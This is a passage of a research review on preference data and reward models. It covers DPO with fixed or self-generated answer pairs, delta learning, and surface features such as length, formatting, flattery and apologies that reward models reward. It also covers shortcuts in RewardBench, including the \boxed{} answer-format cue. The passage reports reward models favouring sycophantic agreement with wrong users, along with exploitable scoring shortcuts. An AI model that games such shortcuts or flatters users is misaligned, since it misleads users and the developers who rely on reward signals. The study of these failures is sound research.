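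When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It scored nearly all of GPT-4o's answers close to 1 and nearly all of the model's own close to 0. When the model had written both answers, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores overlapped.

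Low separability wasn't ideal either. When Wang and colleagues plotted attack success against the classifier's loss for all the models and datasets, the safest models came from moderately separable data. They suggest that pairs that are very hard to separate may differ too little in safety or carry contradictory labels. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in who wrote and labelled the answers, so the plot doesn't isolate the effect of separability.

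They then looked for the feature that gave the label away, using the pairs that set a human-chosen answer against the model's own, where attacks had succeeded 51% of the time. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers lowered the figure to 49%. Removing stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols raised it to 60%. Keeping only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results rule out a large drop in attack success but not a small one. The controls also removed one difference at a time, and as the example with three features showed, the label can remain easy to predict after one is gone.

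Another difficulty is that self-generated pairs have two advantages at once. The same model writes both answers, so the writer's identity doesn't reveal the label. The trained model would also be likely to give these answers, so each update acts directly on its own behaviour. The toy model of DPO in the previous section gave some reason to think this second advantage matters, since training did less damage when the starting model already gave both answers a fair amount of probability.

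The human-labelled dataset helps a little to separate the two explanations. Other models wrote both of its answers, so it lacks the second advantage, but none of them had a fixed role. By GPT-4o's grades, its result of 26% is much better than the 54% to 57% of the fixed pairings but worse than the 14% of self-generated data, as one would expect if fixed roles and unfamiliar answers both did harm. The comparison isn't clean, because people assigned this dataset's labels while a reward model assigned the others, and because Wang and colleagues had already trained all six models on answers from the same dataset.

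A simpler problem may also have contributed. Nobody checked which answer in each fixed pair was safer, so if the trained model had already refused a harmful request, the recipe marked its refusal as rejected and trained the model against it.

The effect seems specific to safety. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with general-purpose prompts, the average over five general benchmarks barely changed with the source of the answers, though some individual scores changed more. With GPT-4o's answers, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 11 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 10 points lower on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, than it did with the original dataset.

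### Why weak pairs can still improve a strong model

Geng and colleagues make the best case for fixed pairs. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is as good as what it already writes. Training the model to prefer the better answer to the weaker one would then improve it, even if training it to imitate the better answer would make it worse.

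A simple test used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After supervised training on answers with 3 headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred 3 headings to 2, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels brought the number down to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows why a writer's habits matter, since a purely stylistic difference of one heading was enough for DPO to push the model far beyond anything in the data.

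The next experiment applied the idea to real post-training. It started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had not yet had preference training, and used Qwen 2.5 3B to write the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write the rejected ones. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as the judge. In a similar comparison with OLMo-2-7B, the average was 55.0 when the same model always wrote the chosen answers and 54.8 when a judge picked them from a pool.

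Model size was a fairly good guide to quality. When GPT-4o compared the same answers, it agreed with the size-based label in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Knowing which model wrote an answer is therefore a weaker cue to GPT-4o's labels than to the size-based labels, which it predicts every time. If reliance on this cue had been holding the trained model back, weakening it should have helped, and it didn't. This is only modest evidence against the shortcut account, because a cue that is right about 80% of the time is still strong.

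Geng and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which a student and two teachers are directions in a high-dimensional space. A direction's accuracy depends on its angle to the correct one, θ*. Training moves the student along

v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the better teacher and θ_r the worse one, both scaled to length one. Since θ_c is closer to θ*, v points partly towards θ*. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. In high dimensions these are mostly unrelated to the student's errors, so they rarely make them worse. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, they show that at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

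The guarantee only covers a limited amount of training. If all the errors in this example are unrelated, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training indefinitely lowers it to about 57%, below either teacher, because the student ends up pointing along v, which mostly has nothing to do with correctness. That unrelated part includes any stylistic habit that separates the two writers.

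Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones, with the rejected answers coming from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. In both, the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. Even the rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own, so Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

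Their safety results were also mixed. Average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pair. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the label may have favored the less safe answers. In that case, the label would reflect a real difference in quality, but in reverse, rather than a shortcut. A reversed label can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with a Llama pair whose larger model was the safer one, and to 79.1 with the official Tülu 3 data.

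### Later tests of delta learning

Curci and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, used delta learning and found that it complemented judged data.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested this on mathematical reasoning. They used one weak model, s1-3B, to write all the rejected answers and progressively stronger models to write the chosen ones. As the gap between the writers widened, the trained model's scores hardly changed in mathematics but rose steadily in science and code. A judge model also found larger differences in the quality of the reasoning. On a five-point scale, the gap in how well each step followed from the last grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to these larger differences in quality. The stronger writers were probably also easier to recognise, though the study didn't measure this. Even so,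 a recognisable writer evidently doesn't always spoil training.

In another experiment, they took both answers from the same model, Nemotron-4B, so the writer's identity could not reveal the label. They trained on every combination of correct and incorrect answers, including pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one. The starting model scored about 71.1% on mathematics, and the four trained versions scored between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but it scored only 1.1 points higher than the worst combination. A small benchmark gain after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the intended preference. With general chat data, however, Geng and colleagues found that reversing the labels turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

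Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on answers from several pairs of models, each pair made up of a larger and a smaller model from the same family. Training on all the pairs together did worse than training on the best single pair, and training on them one after another left Qwen3-8B worse than when it started. Training a separate set of small weight changes on each pair and then merging them worked better, raising the average on reasoning tasks by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair. In the joint training, the smaller model in each family still wrote only rejected answers. Adding pairs of this kind increases the variety of writers, but each writer's answers are still either all chosen or all rejected.

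### Two meanings of multi-model data

Curci and colleagues find multi-model data better than data from a single pair of models, while Wang and colleagues find it worse than data from a single model. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since they compare multi-model data with different baselines.

| Who wrote the answers | How well the writer's identity predicts the label | Term in Curci and colleagues | Term in Wang and colleagues |
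|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources with fixed roles | Perfectly | Single pair | Multi-model |
| Many models, with a judge assigning the labels | Partly | Multi-model | Multi-model |
| One model writes both answers | Not at all | Not tested | Single-model |

In both studies, results were worst when one model always wrote the preferred answers and another always wrote the rejected ones. Results were better when a judge labeled answers from a pool. Only Wang and colleagues tested pairs in which one model wrote both answers. The agreement between the studies is limited because Curci and colleagues measured general abilities, and Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between sources on those.

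The conflict between Curci and colleagues and Geng and colleagues is harder to resolve because both compared a fixed pair with a judged pool on general benchmarks. They used different generators, prompts and starting models. Curci and colleagues also discarded answers that reached the length limit. Geng and colleagues suspect that their rejected answers were longer on average because the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the limit. These answers are easy to recognise but useful to learn to avoid, so they may have made the fixed pair look better. A good next step would be to run a style-only classifier on Geng and colleagues' pairs. If it separated them as easily as it separated Curci and colleagues' pairs, separability alone couldn't explain why one fixed pair worked and the others didn't.

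### How a writer's reputation affects judged data

When a judge chooses the preferred answer, knowing which model wrote each answer is less informative but rarely useless, because some models write better answers than others. For example, in one video generation benchmark that *IsoVRBench* (2026) examines, Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%. Across several such benchmarks, the names of the two generators were enough to predict 74.1% to 78.2% of human preferences. VideoReward, a reward model that processes the videos, was less accurate.

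Reward models for text seem to learn such reputations too. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which users rated answers from 21 language models. They trained the same reward model 25 times on different parts of the data, so that each pair was in the training set 20 times and outside it 5 times. To measure how much the model memorised a pair, they took its average probability of a correct prediction when the pair was in the training set and subtracted the average when it was not. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.4 would give a difference of 0.5.

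They then tested which properties of the answers explained these results. In PRISM, the best explanation was which models had written the answers. The reward model ranked the 21 writers much as users did, and it did badly on new pairs in which the user had preferred the answer from the writer that was usually less popular. Its performance suffered much less when such pairs were in the training set. It appears to have learned to favour the writers that users usually preferred, and to have memorised the exceptions.

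The reward model correctly predicted only 63% to 65% of preferences in PRISM, so a writer's identity can influence a model whose accuracy is far from perfect. The evidence is correlational, and each pair was held out of training only five times, so the estimates are noisy. The main reward model had only 1 billion parameters, though a less extensive check with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

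Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second dataset, in which one Llama model had written every answer, so the writer's identity could no longer reveal the label. But the reward model learned a different pattern that came from how the researchers had built the dataset. It did much worse on new pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less formal education.

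## How length, format and stock phrases can reveal the label

Mixing generators makes the writer's identity a weaker clue to the label, but answers still differ in length, layout and phrasing. In datasets labelled by people or by a judge model, each of these features usually predicts the label only slightly better than chance. Reward models' scores often track these features far more consistently than the labels do.

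### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023), an early study of length in preference training, found that the longer answer was preferred slightly more than half the time in every dataset it examined. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements on helpful and harmless dialogue, chosen answers are only slightly longer on average, at 956 characters compared with 940 for rejected ones, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

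*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counts words, lists and bold text in four collections of preference pairs. In Chatbot Arena, website visitors vote between two models' answers. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares answers from 258 models with its own. The values in the accuracy columns below come from applying the previous section's formula, ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|, to the paper's counts.

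| Dataset | Labels from | Average words (chosen / rejected) | Answers with a list (chosen / rejected) | Accuracy from lists alone | Answers with bold text (chosen / rejected) | Accuracy from bold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed sources | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% | 52.1% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 50.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% | 53.6% | 7.6% / 4.5% | 51.5% |
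| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% | 53.3% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 50.3% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% | 55.9% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 63.0% |

None of these datasets is close to trivially separable by one format feature. AlpacaEval has the largest gaps, but GPT-4 wrote one answer in every pair, so some of the gap in bold text may come from how GPT-4 formats its answers.

Reward models trained on such data often gave longer answers higher scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, examined 33 models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs for testing reward models. The correlation between score and length, ignoring its sign, averaged 0.29. Huang and colleagues corrected each margin by subtracting the part that length alone would predict:

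corrected margin = (r_chosen − r_rejected) − [r̂(ℓ_chosen) − r̂(ℓ_rejected)]

The correction uses the typical score of answers of about the same length, estimated by local regression. It lowered the average correlation to 0.02. A version that first subtracted a fixed penalty per character raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average. The same kind of correction for headings, lists and bold text raised it by at most 1.86 points.

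The method assumes that, on average, an answer's quality does not depend on its length. Where longer answers are better, it also removes some information about quality. The gains suggest that the length component of these models' scores lowered their overall accuracy on RewardBench.

Those results describe the models of 2024. Developers have since curated training data to remove the preference for length, which has sometimes produced a preference against it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. An older reward model did no better than chance when both answers were of normal length, but usually chose the correct answer when it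 was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to it.

One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27 between length and score. A reward model can therefore penalise padding and still favour longer answers on average, perhaps because they often contain more information.

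### Lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of format alone on reward models by removing one pattern, such as bold text, from answers that contained it. This produced 200 pairs per pattern, with the same wording in both versions. A model unaffected by format would choose each version about half the time. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow-Preference collection, chose the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the list version in 68.5%. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, chose the bold version in 98% of pairs and the list version in 50.5%. Zephyr, a DPO model, chose the bold version in only 37.5%.

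Bold text predicts the label with 50.3% accuracy in RLHFlow-Preference, while FsfairX chooses the bold version 95.5% of the time. This gap could greatly overstate how much FsfairX exaggerates the pattern, because the test measures how consistently a model prefers bold text, but not how strongly. A model that adds just 0.1 to the score of any answer with bold text will choose the bold version every time if nothing else differs. On ordinary pairs, where the answers differ in substance, the same bonus would rarely change the ranking.

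Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every pair containing the pattern from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added a few pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the formatted one always preferred. The table shows how often the resulting reward models chose the formatted version.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose the list | Chose the bold text |
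|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough partly because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, so the model could lower its loss on these pairs only by rewarding format. Zhang and colleagues had also removed all the pairs that could have taught it otherwise. The same 100 pairs would probably have less effect in a dataset where rejected answers often contain lists too.

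People share some of these preferences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated method to find features that predict human choices, adjusting for length. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. A single language model wrote all the candidate answers in Community Alignment, so differences between generators can't explain this drop. However, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs. A reward model that always favours lists would match the majority's preference but score the answers these annotators prefer too low.

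### Padding, jargon and vagueness

Removing bold text from an answer is easy, but making the answer vaguer without changing anything else is harder. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to vary five features one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each answer, a language model wrote a version that exaggerated the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites were compared with each other because traces of rewriting could distinguish a rewrite from the original.

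Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 such pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three general language models acting as judges. The models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Averaged over the five features, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Random choices would conflict in about 50%.

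Disagreement varied widely between features. For structure, the reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, so people mostly shared their strong preference for lists. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. The three language model judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

Some of this conflict is noise. If people barely care which version they get, a majority vote of three is close to a coin flip, and any model will disagree with it about half the time. The conflict is clearer in the correlations between having more of a feature and winning. Across the five features, these averaged −0.12 (weak) for people and +0.36 (moderate) for a reward model.

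Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one used it. A reward model that learned the preference for structure exactly would add ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to the score of a structured answer. It would then choose the structured version in every pair that differed only in structure, so a model could reach the 89.5% without exaggerating the annotators' preference.

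Jargon is different because people's preference for it changed between the two settings. In the training data, answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost, but people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs. This is probably because technical terms in ordinary answers tend to accompany expertise, which annotators value. The rewriting added the terms without the expertise, and the reward models still rewarded them.

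### Agreement with the user

Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often human preference data reward sycophancy. A language model graded answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it, and the paper compared the grades of preferred and rejected answers.

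| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Accuracy from agreeableness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 55.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 54.3% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 50.8% |

The last column counts ties as half. As with format, the association is weak, and much of it may be justified, because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. For valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. More worryingly, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena for moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer to such claims lost slightly more often than it won.

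Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data don't support the claim that annotators generally reward flattery. They also note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, annotators could reward agreement because the claims are valid, and a model trained on the dataset could still learn that agreement in general earns reward.

Fein and colleagues found reward models that favored agreement with the user, even when the user was wrong. They selected questions on which a reward model already gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models they tested preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, but it also followed wrong ones 58% of the time. They tried to remove the direction in the models' internal representations that corresponded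 to agreement, but couldn't reduce harmful agreement without losing some helpful agreement or introducing other drawbacks.

### Stock phrases and refusals

Some phrases make an answer more or less likely to be preferred, regardless of what the rest of it says. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that answers expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question had a win rate 14 points lower. When Fein and colleagues added a short statement of doubt to correct answers, reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the statement of doubt to the same answer with it, even though the doubt was justified.

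Apologies cause a similar problem in safety data. Language models often apologize when they refuse harmful requests, so apologies and safe answers tend to appear together. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, separated the two by adding an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. They asked 11 language models which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic version, whose wins exceeded its losses by 97 percentage points. The difference was at least 39 points for nine of the 11 judges, while Command R leaned almost as strongly the other way.

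The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. The judges were general language models, not trained reward models, but developers often use such judges to label preference pairs, so their errors can enter the training data.

Refusals affect the label in opposite directions in different datasets. In HH-RLHF, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower than refusals. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. Many of those refusals were appropriate responses to toxic requests.

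A reward model trained on the Arena data learned the preference against refusing. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, it picked the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reversing the labels of 1,000 training pairs in which the unsafe answer had won raised its accuracy to 46.2%, which suggests that those pairs were a major cause of the low score.

The direction can change within one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues counted the RewardBench pairs in which only one answer contains a list, which make up about 4% of the chat category and 12% of the safety category. The answer with the list is the chosen one in 85% of these pairs in chat, but in only 31% in safety. Harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, and a refusal rarely needs a list.

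### When a surface feature is legitimate

If the intended criterion is harmlessness, refusing to explain how to build a bomb makes an answer better, and a reward model should learn to favour the refusal. Adding an apology before the same instructions doesn't make them safer. If the criterion is what visitors to Chatbot Arena enjoy, a refusal is usually a fault. The labels alone don't show which criterion a developer intended.

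Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a formal version of the distinction. Let R be the true reward, meaning the quality that the developer wants, and let φ₁, …, φ_K be a list of measurable features, such as length and politeness. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[R | prompt, all the other features] does not depend on φᵢ

for answers drawn from a given collection. In words, once the prompt and the other features are known, φᵢ provides no further information about average quality. Otherwise the feature is structurally relevant.

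Whether length counts as spurious depends on which other features are in the list. Suppose the criterion is how many relevant facts an answer contains, and longer answers usually contain more. If the list includes that number, length adds no information and is spurious. If the list includes only length, politeness and formatting, length is a proxy for the missing count and becomes structurally relevant. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can classify length this way, and that preference data alone can't fully separate features that cause quality from features that only accompany it.

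In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for long pieces of writing, short answers are more common among the rejected texts than among the chosen ones. *Long-form RewardBench* reasonably argues that this need not be a bias, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer answers often contain more useful information. But a model that counted words would also gain from the imbalance, so a high score doesn't show that a reward model recognises useful detail.

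For their mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues chose a narrower target than making scores unrelated to length. They required only that extra words not change the score when the correctness of the answer stays the same, so a long answer can still win because it is right. Removing length from consideration altogether can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small Llama model, its answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

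Even when the criterion is what people prefer, some features that predict their choices are not legitimate. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn to score such answers lower on every prompt, including those that ask about sustainability.

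People sometimes prefer the less elaborate answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. A reward model that favours length and formatting gets these pairs wrong, even if its only purpose is to predict Arena voters' preferences.

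## Why reward model benchmarks reached near-perfect scores

Public benchmarks for comparing reward models can contain the same shortcuts as training data. RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in March 2024, became the most widely used of these benchmarks. By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on it.

### How RewardBench came together

Before RewardBench, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *RewardBench* that annotator disagreement limits accuracy on such data to 60–70%, and that newer datasets such as UltraFeedback had no test set. They wanted pairs in which one answer was better for a reason people could verify, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. They argue that a good reward model should judge every such pair correctly, so a perfect score was the goal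 from the start.

They assembled 2,985 pairs, mostly from existing sources.

| Section | Pairs | Typical chosen answer | Typical rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Follows a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | Complies with the harmful request, or refuses the harmless one |
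| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics or code | Incorrect mathematics or code |

A fifth section reused test sets from older preference datasets and counted half as much as each of the others. The metric is preference accuracy, so random guessing scores 50%.

In 100 of the chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote the rejected one. In two more subsets of 95 pairs each, one model also wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one. Knowing which model wrote an answer is therefore enough to label it in 290 of the 358 chat pairs. Lambert and colleagues controlled for length in one of these subsets, where chosen answers averaged 1,790 characters and rejected ones 1,774. More than ten reward models still scored above 90% on it. Length alone can't explain those scores, but other differences in how the models write might.

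The best model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9% on Chat, 92.2% on Safety, 97.3% on Reasoning and 76.8% on Chat Hard, an average of 90.8%. Raising the average to 95% with the other three scores unchanged would have required 93.6% on Chat Hard. Much of the later progress probably came from Chat Hard, since the other sections had little room to improve.

### The box around the answer

The Reasoning section includes 447 pairs of solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The chosen answer is the reference solution, and the rejected answer is an incorrect solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every chosen answer puts its final result inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a box around it, while every rejected answer puts the result under the heading `# Answer`. The presence of `\boxed{}` alone therefore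 predicts the label with 100% accuracy.

Lambert and colleagues gave mathematics and code equal weight, so these 447 pairs determine half of the Reasoning score. Individual models' results on these pairs are hard to explain by mathematical ability. The code column in the table below averages six programming languages.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8 billion parameters) | 98.7% | 96.1% |
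| OpenAssistant Pythia (1.4 billion) | 95.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen1.5-Chat (1.8 billion) | 86.4% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.3% | 98.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.1% | 96.3% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 4.3% | 63.7% |

The small Pythia model wasn't much better than chance at telling correct code from buggy code, yet it far outscored GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on mathematics. Its overall Reasoning score was 77.5%, almost the same as Claude 3 Opus's 78.7%.

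DeBERTa's 4.3% is just as suspicious, because random guessing on 447 pairs would usually score within about 5 points of 50%. DeBERTa separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. A model that can't do mathematics couldn't pick wrong solutions so consistently by judging correctness, but it could easily do so by preferring one layout to another.

These scores don't prove that the models relied on the box. The chosen and rejected solutions also came from different writers, so other differences in style may have helped. Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence by swapping the two formats, which lowered accuracy from above 95% to as little as 73%. Lambert and colleagues had themselves warned that formats in the reasoning data might contain spurious correlations.

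### GPT-4's role in Chat Hard

HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang et al.) describes a second artifact. GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

The clearest case is a set of 37 pairs from MT-Bench, a chatbot test in which GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. The chosen answers had ratings of 7 or 8 and the rejected ones 5 or 6. Lambert and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, but they say most differed in style, such as length, and they accepted GPT-4's rating as long as there was some reason for it. A reward model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would have an advantage on these pairs, whether or not people shared those preferences.

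These pairs make up only 8% of Chat Hard, so they can't change the section's score by more than 8 points. GPT-4 also helped create the rejected answers in another 139 pairs. In 47 of them, it wrote an answer that was meant to be unhelpful. In the other 92, it wrote a similar instruction, and the rejected answer responds to that instead of the original. A reward model that favored GPT-4's writing could lose points on some of these pairs, so the size of the overall bias is unclear.

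### Leakage and tuning to the test

Lambert and colleagues mention leakage as a risk for models trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, the sources of the chat pairs. They document a milder overlap in the fifth section, where two of the high-scoring models, UltraRM and PairRM, had trained on other parts of the same datasets. These models had seen many pairs with the same annotators and quirks, though not necessarily the test pairs themselves.

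Memorising individual pairs raises the score less than one might expect. If a model has memorised a share s of the pairs and is right on a share a of the rest, its score is s + (1 − s)a. When a is 90%, memorising 5% of the benchmark raises the score only to 90.5%, and reaching 95% would require memorising half of it. An artifact such as the box can inflate the score more, because a single rule gives the right answer for every pair in the subset.

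Developers can also fit a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly keeping whichever version of their model scores best. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report some indirect evidence of this in *RewardBench 2*. They compared scores on RewardBench and its successor, both for public reward models and for ones they had trained themselves. The two scores were less closely related among the public models, which they interpret as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. Public models also vary more in their training data and design, which could also explain the difference.

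### One writer and three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove the writer's identity as a clue by having GPT-4o write both answers in most pairs. For chat, GPT-4o answered a factual question, then a special prompt made it insert an error. For mathematics and code, it attempted each problem several times, and automatic checks identified a correct and an incorrect attempt.

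The resulting differences can be tiny. One answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and another replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

To measure such effects, Liu and colleagues produced a concise version of every answer, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one. The table shows how often FsfairX, the reward model that strongly favoured bold text in an earlier experiment, picked the correct answer in chat.

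| Chosen answer | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed and formatted | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

Hard accuracy averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Easy accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, and normal accuracy averages the diagonal. FsfairX scores 18.6% on hard, 93.3% on easy and 72.1% on normal, and its overall chat score is 61.3%. The same model had scored 99.4% on RewardBench's Chat section.

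Guessing and judging by style alone both score 50% on RM-Bench. A model that always preferred the more elaborate answer would get 100% on easy comparisons, 0% on hard ones and about 50% when the styles matched. This balance is the design's main strength, because a preference for length or formatting can't raise the overall score by itself.

The safety pairs are an exception to the single-writer rule. GPT-4o wouldn't reliably produce harmful answers, so an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected answer for 284 of the 441 safety prompts. The best model at launch, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 95.7% on safety but 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. The difference in writers may have made the safety pairs easier, though a refusal is also easy to tell from harmful instructions by its content.

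### New prompts and four answers

To address leakage, RewardBench 2 takes about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Many reward model benchmarks borrow their prompts from such tests, which makes it harder to trust claims that the benchmarks predict results on those tests.

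Five of the six sections cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct answer the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

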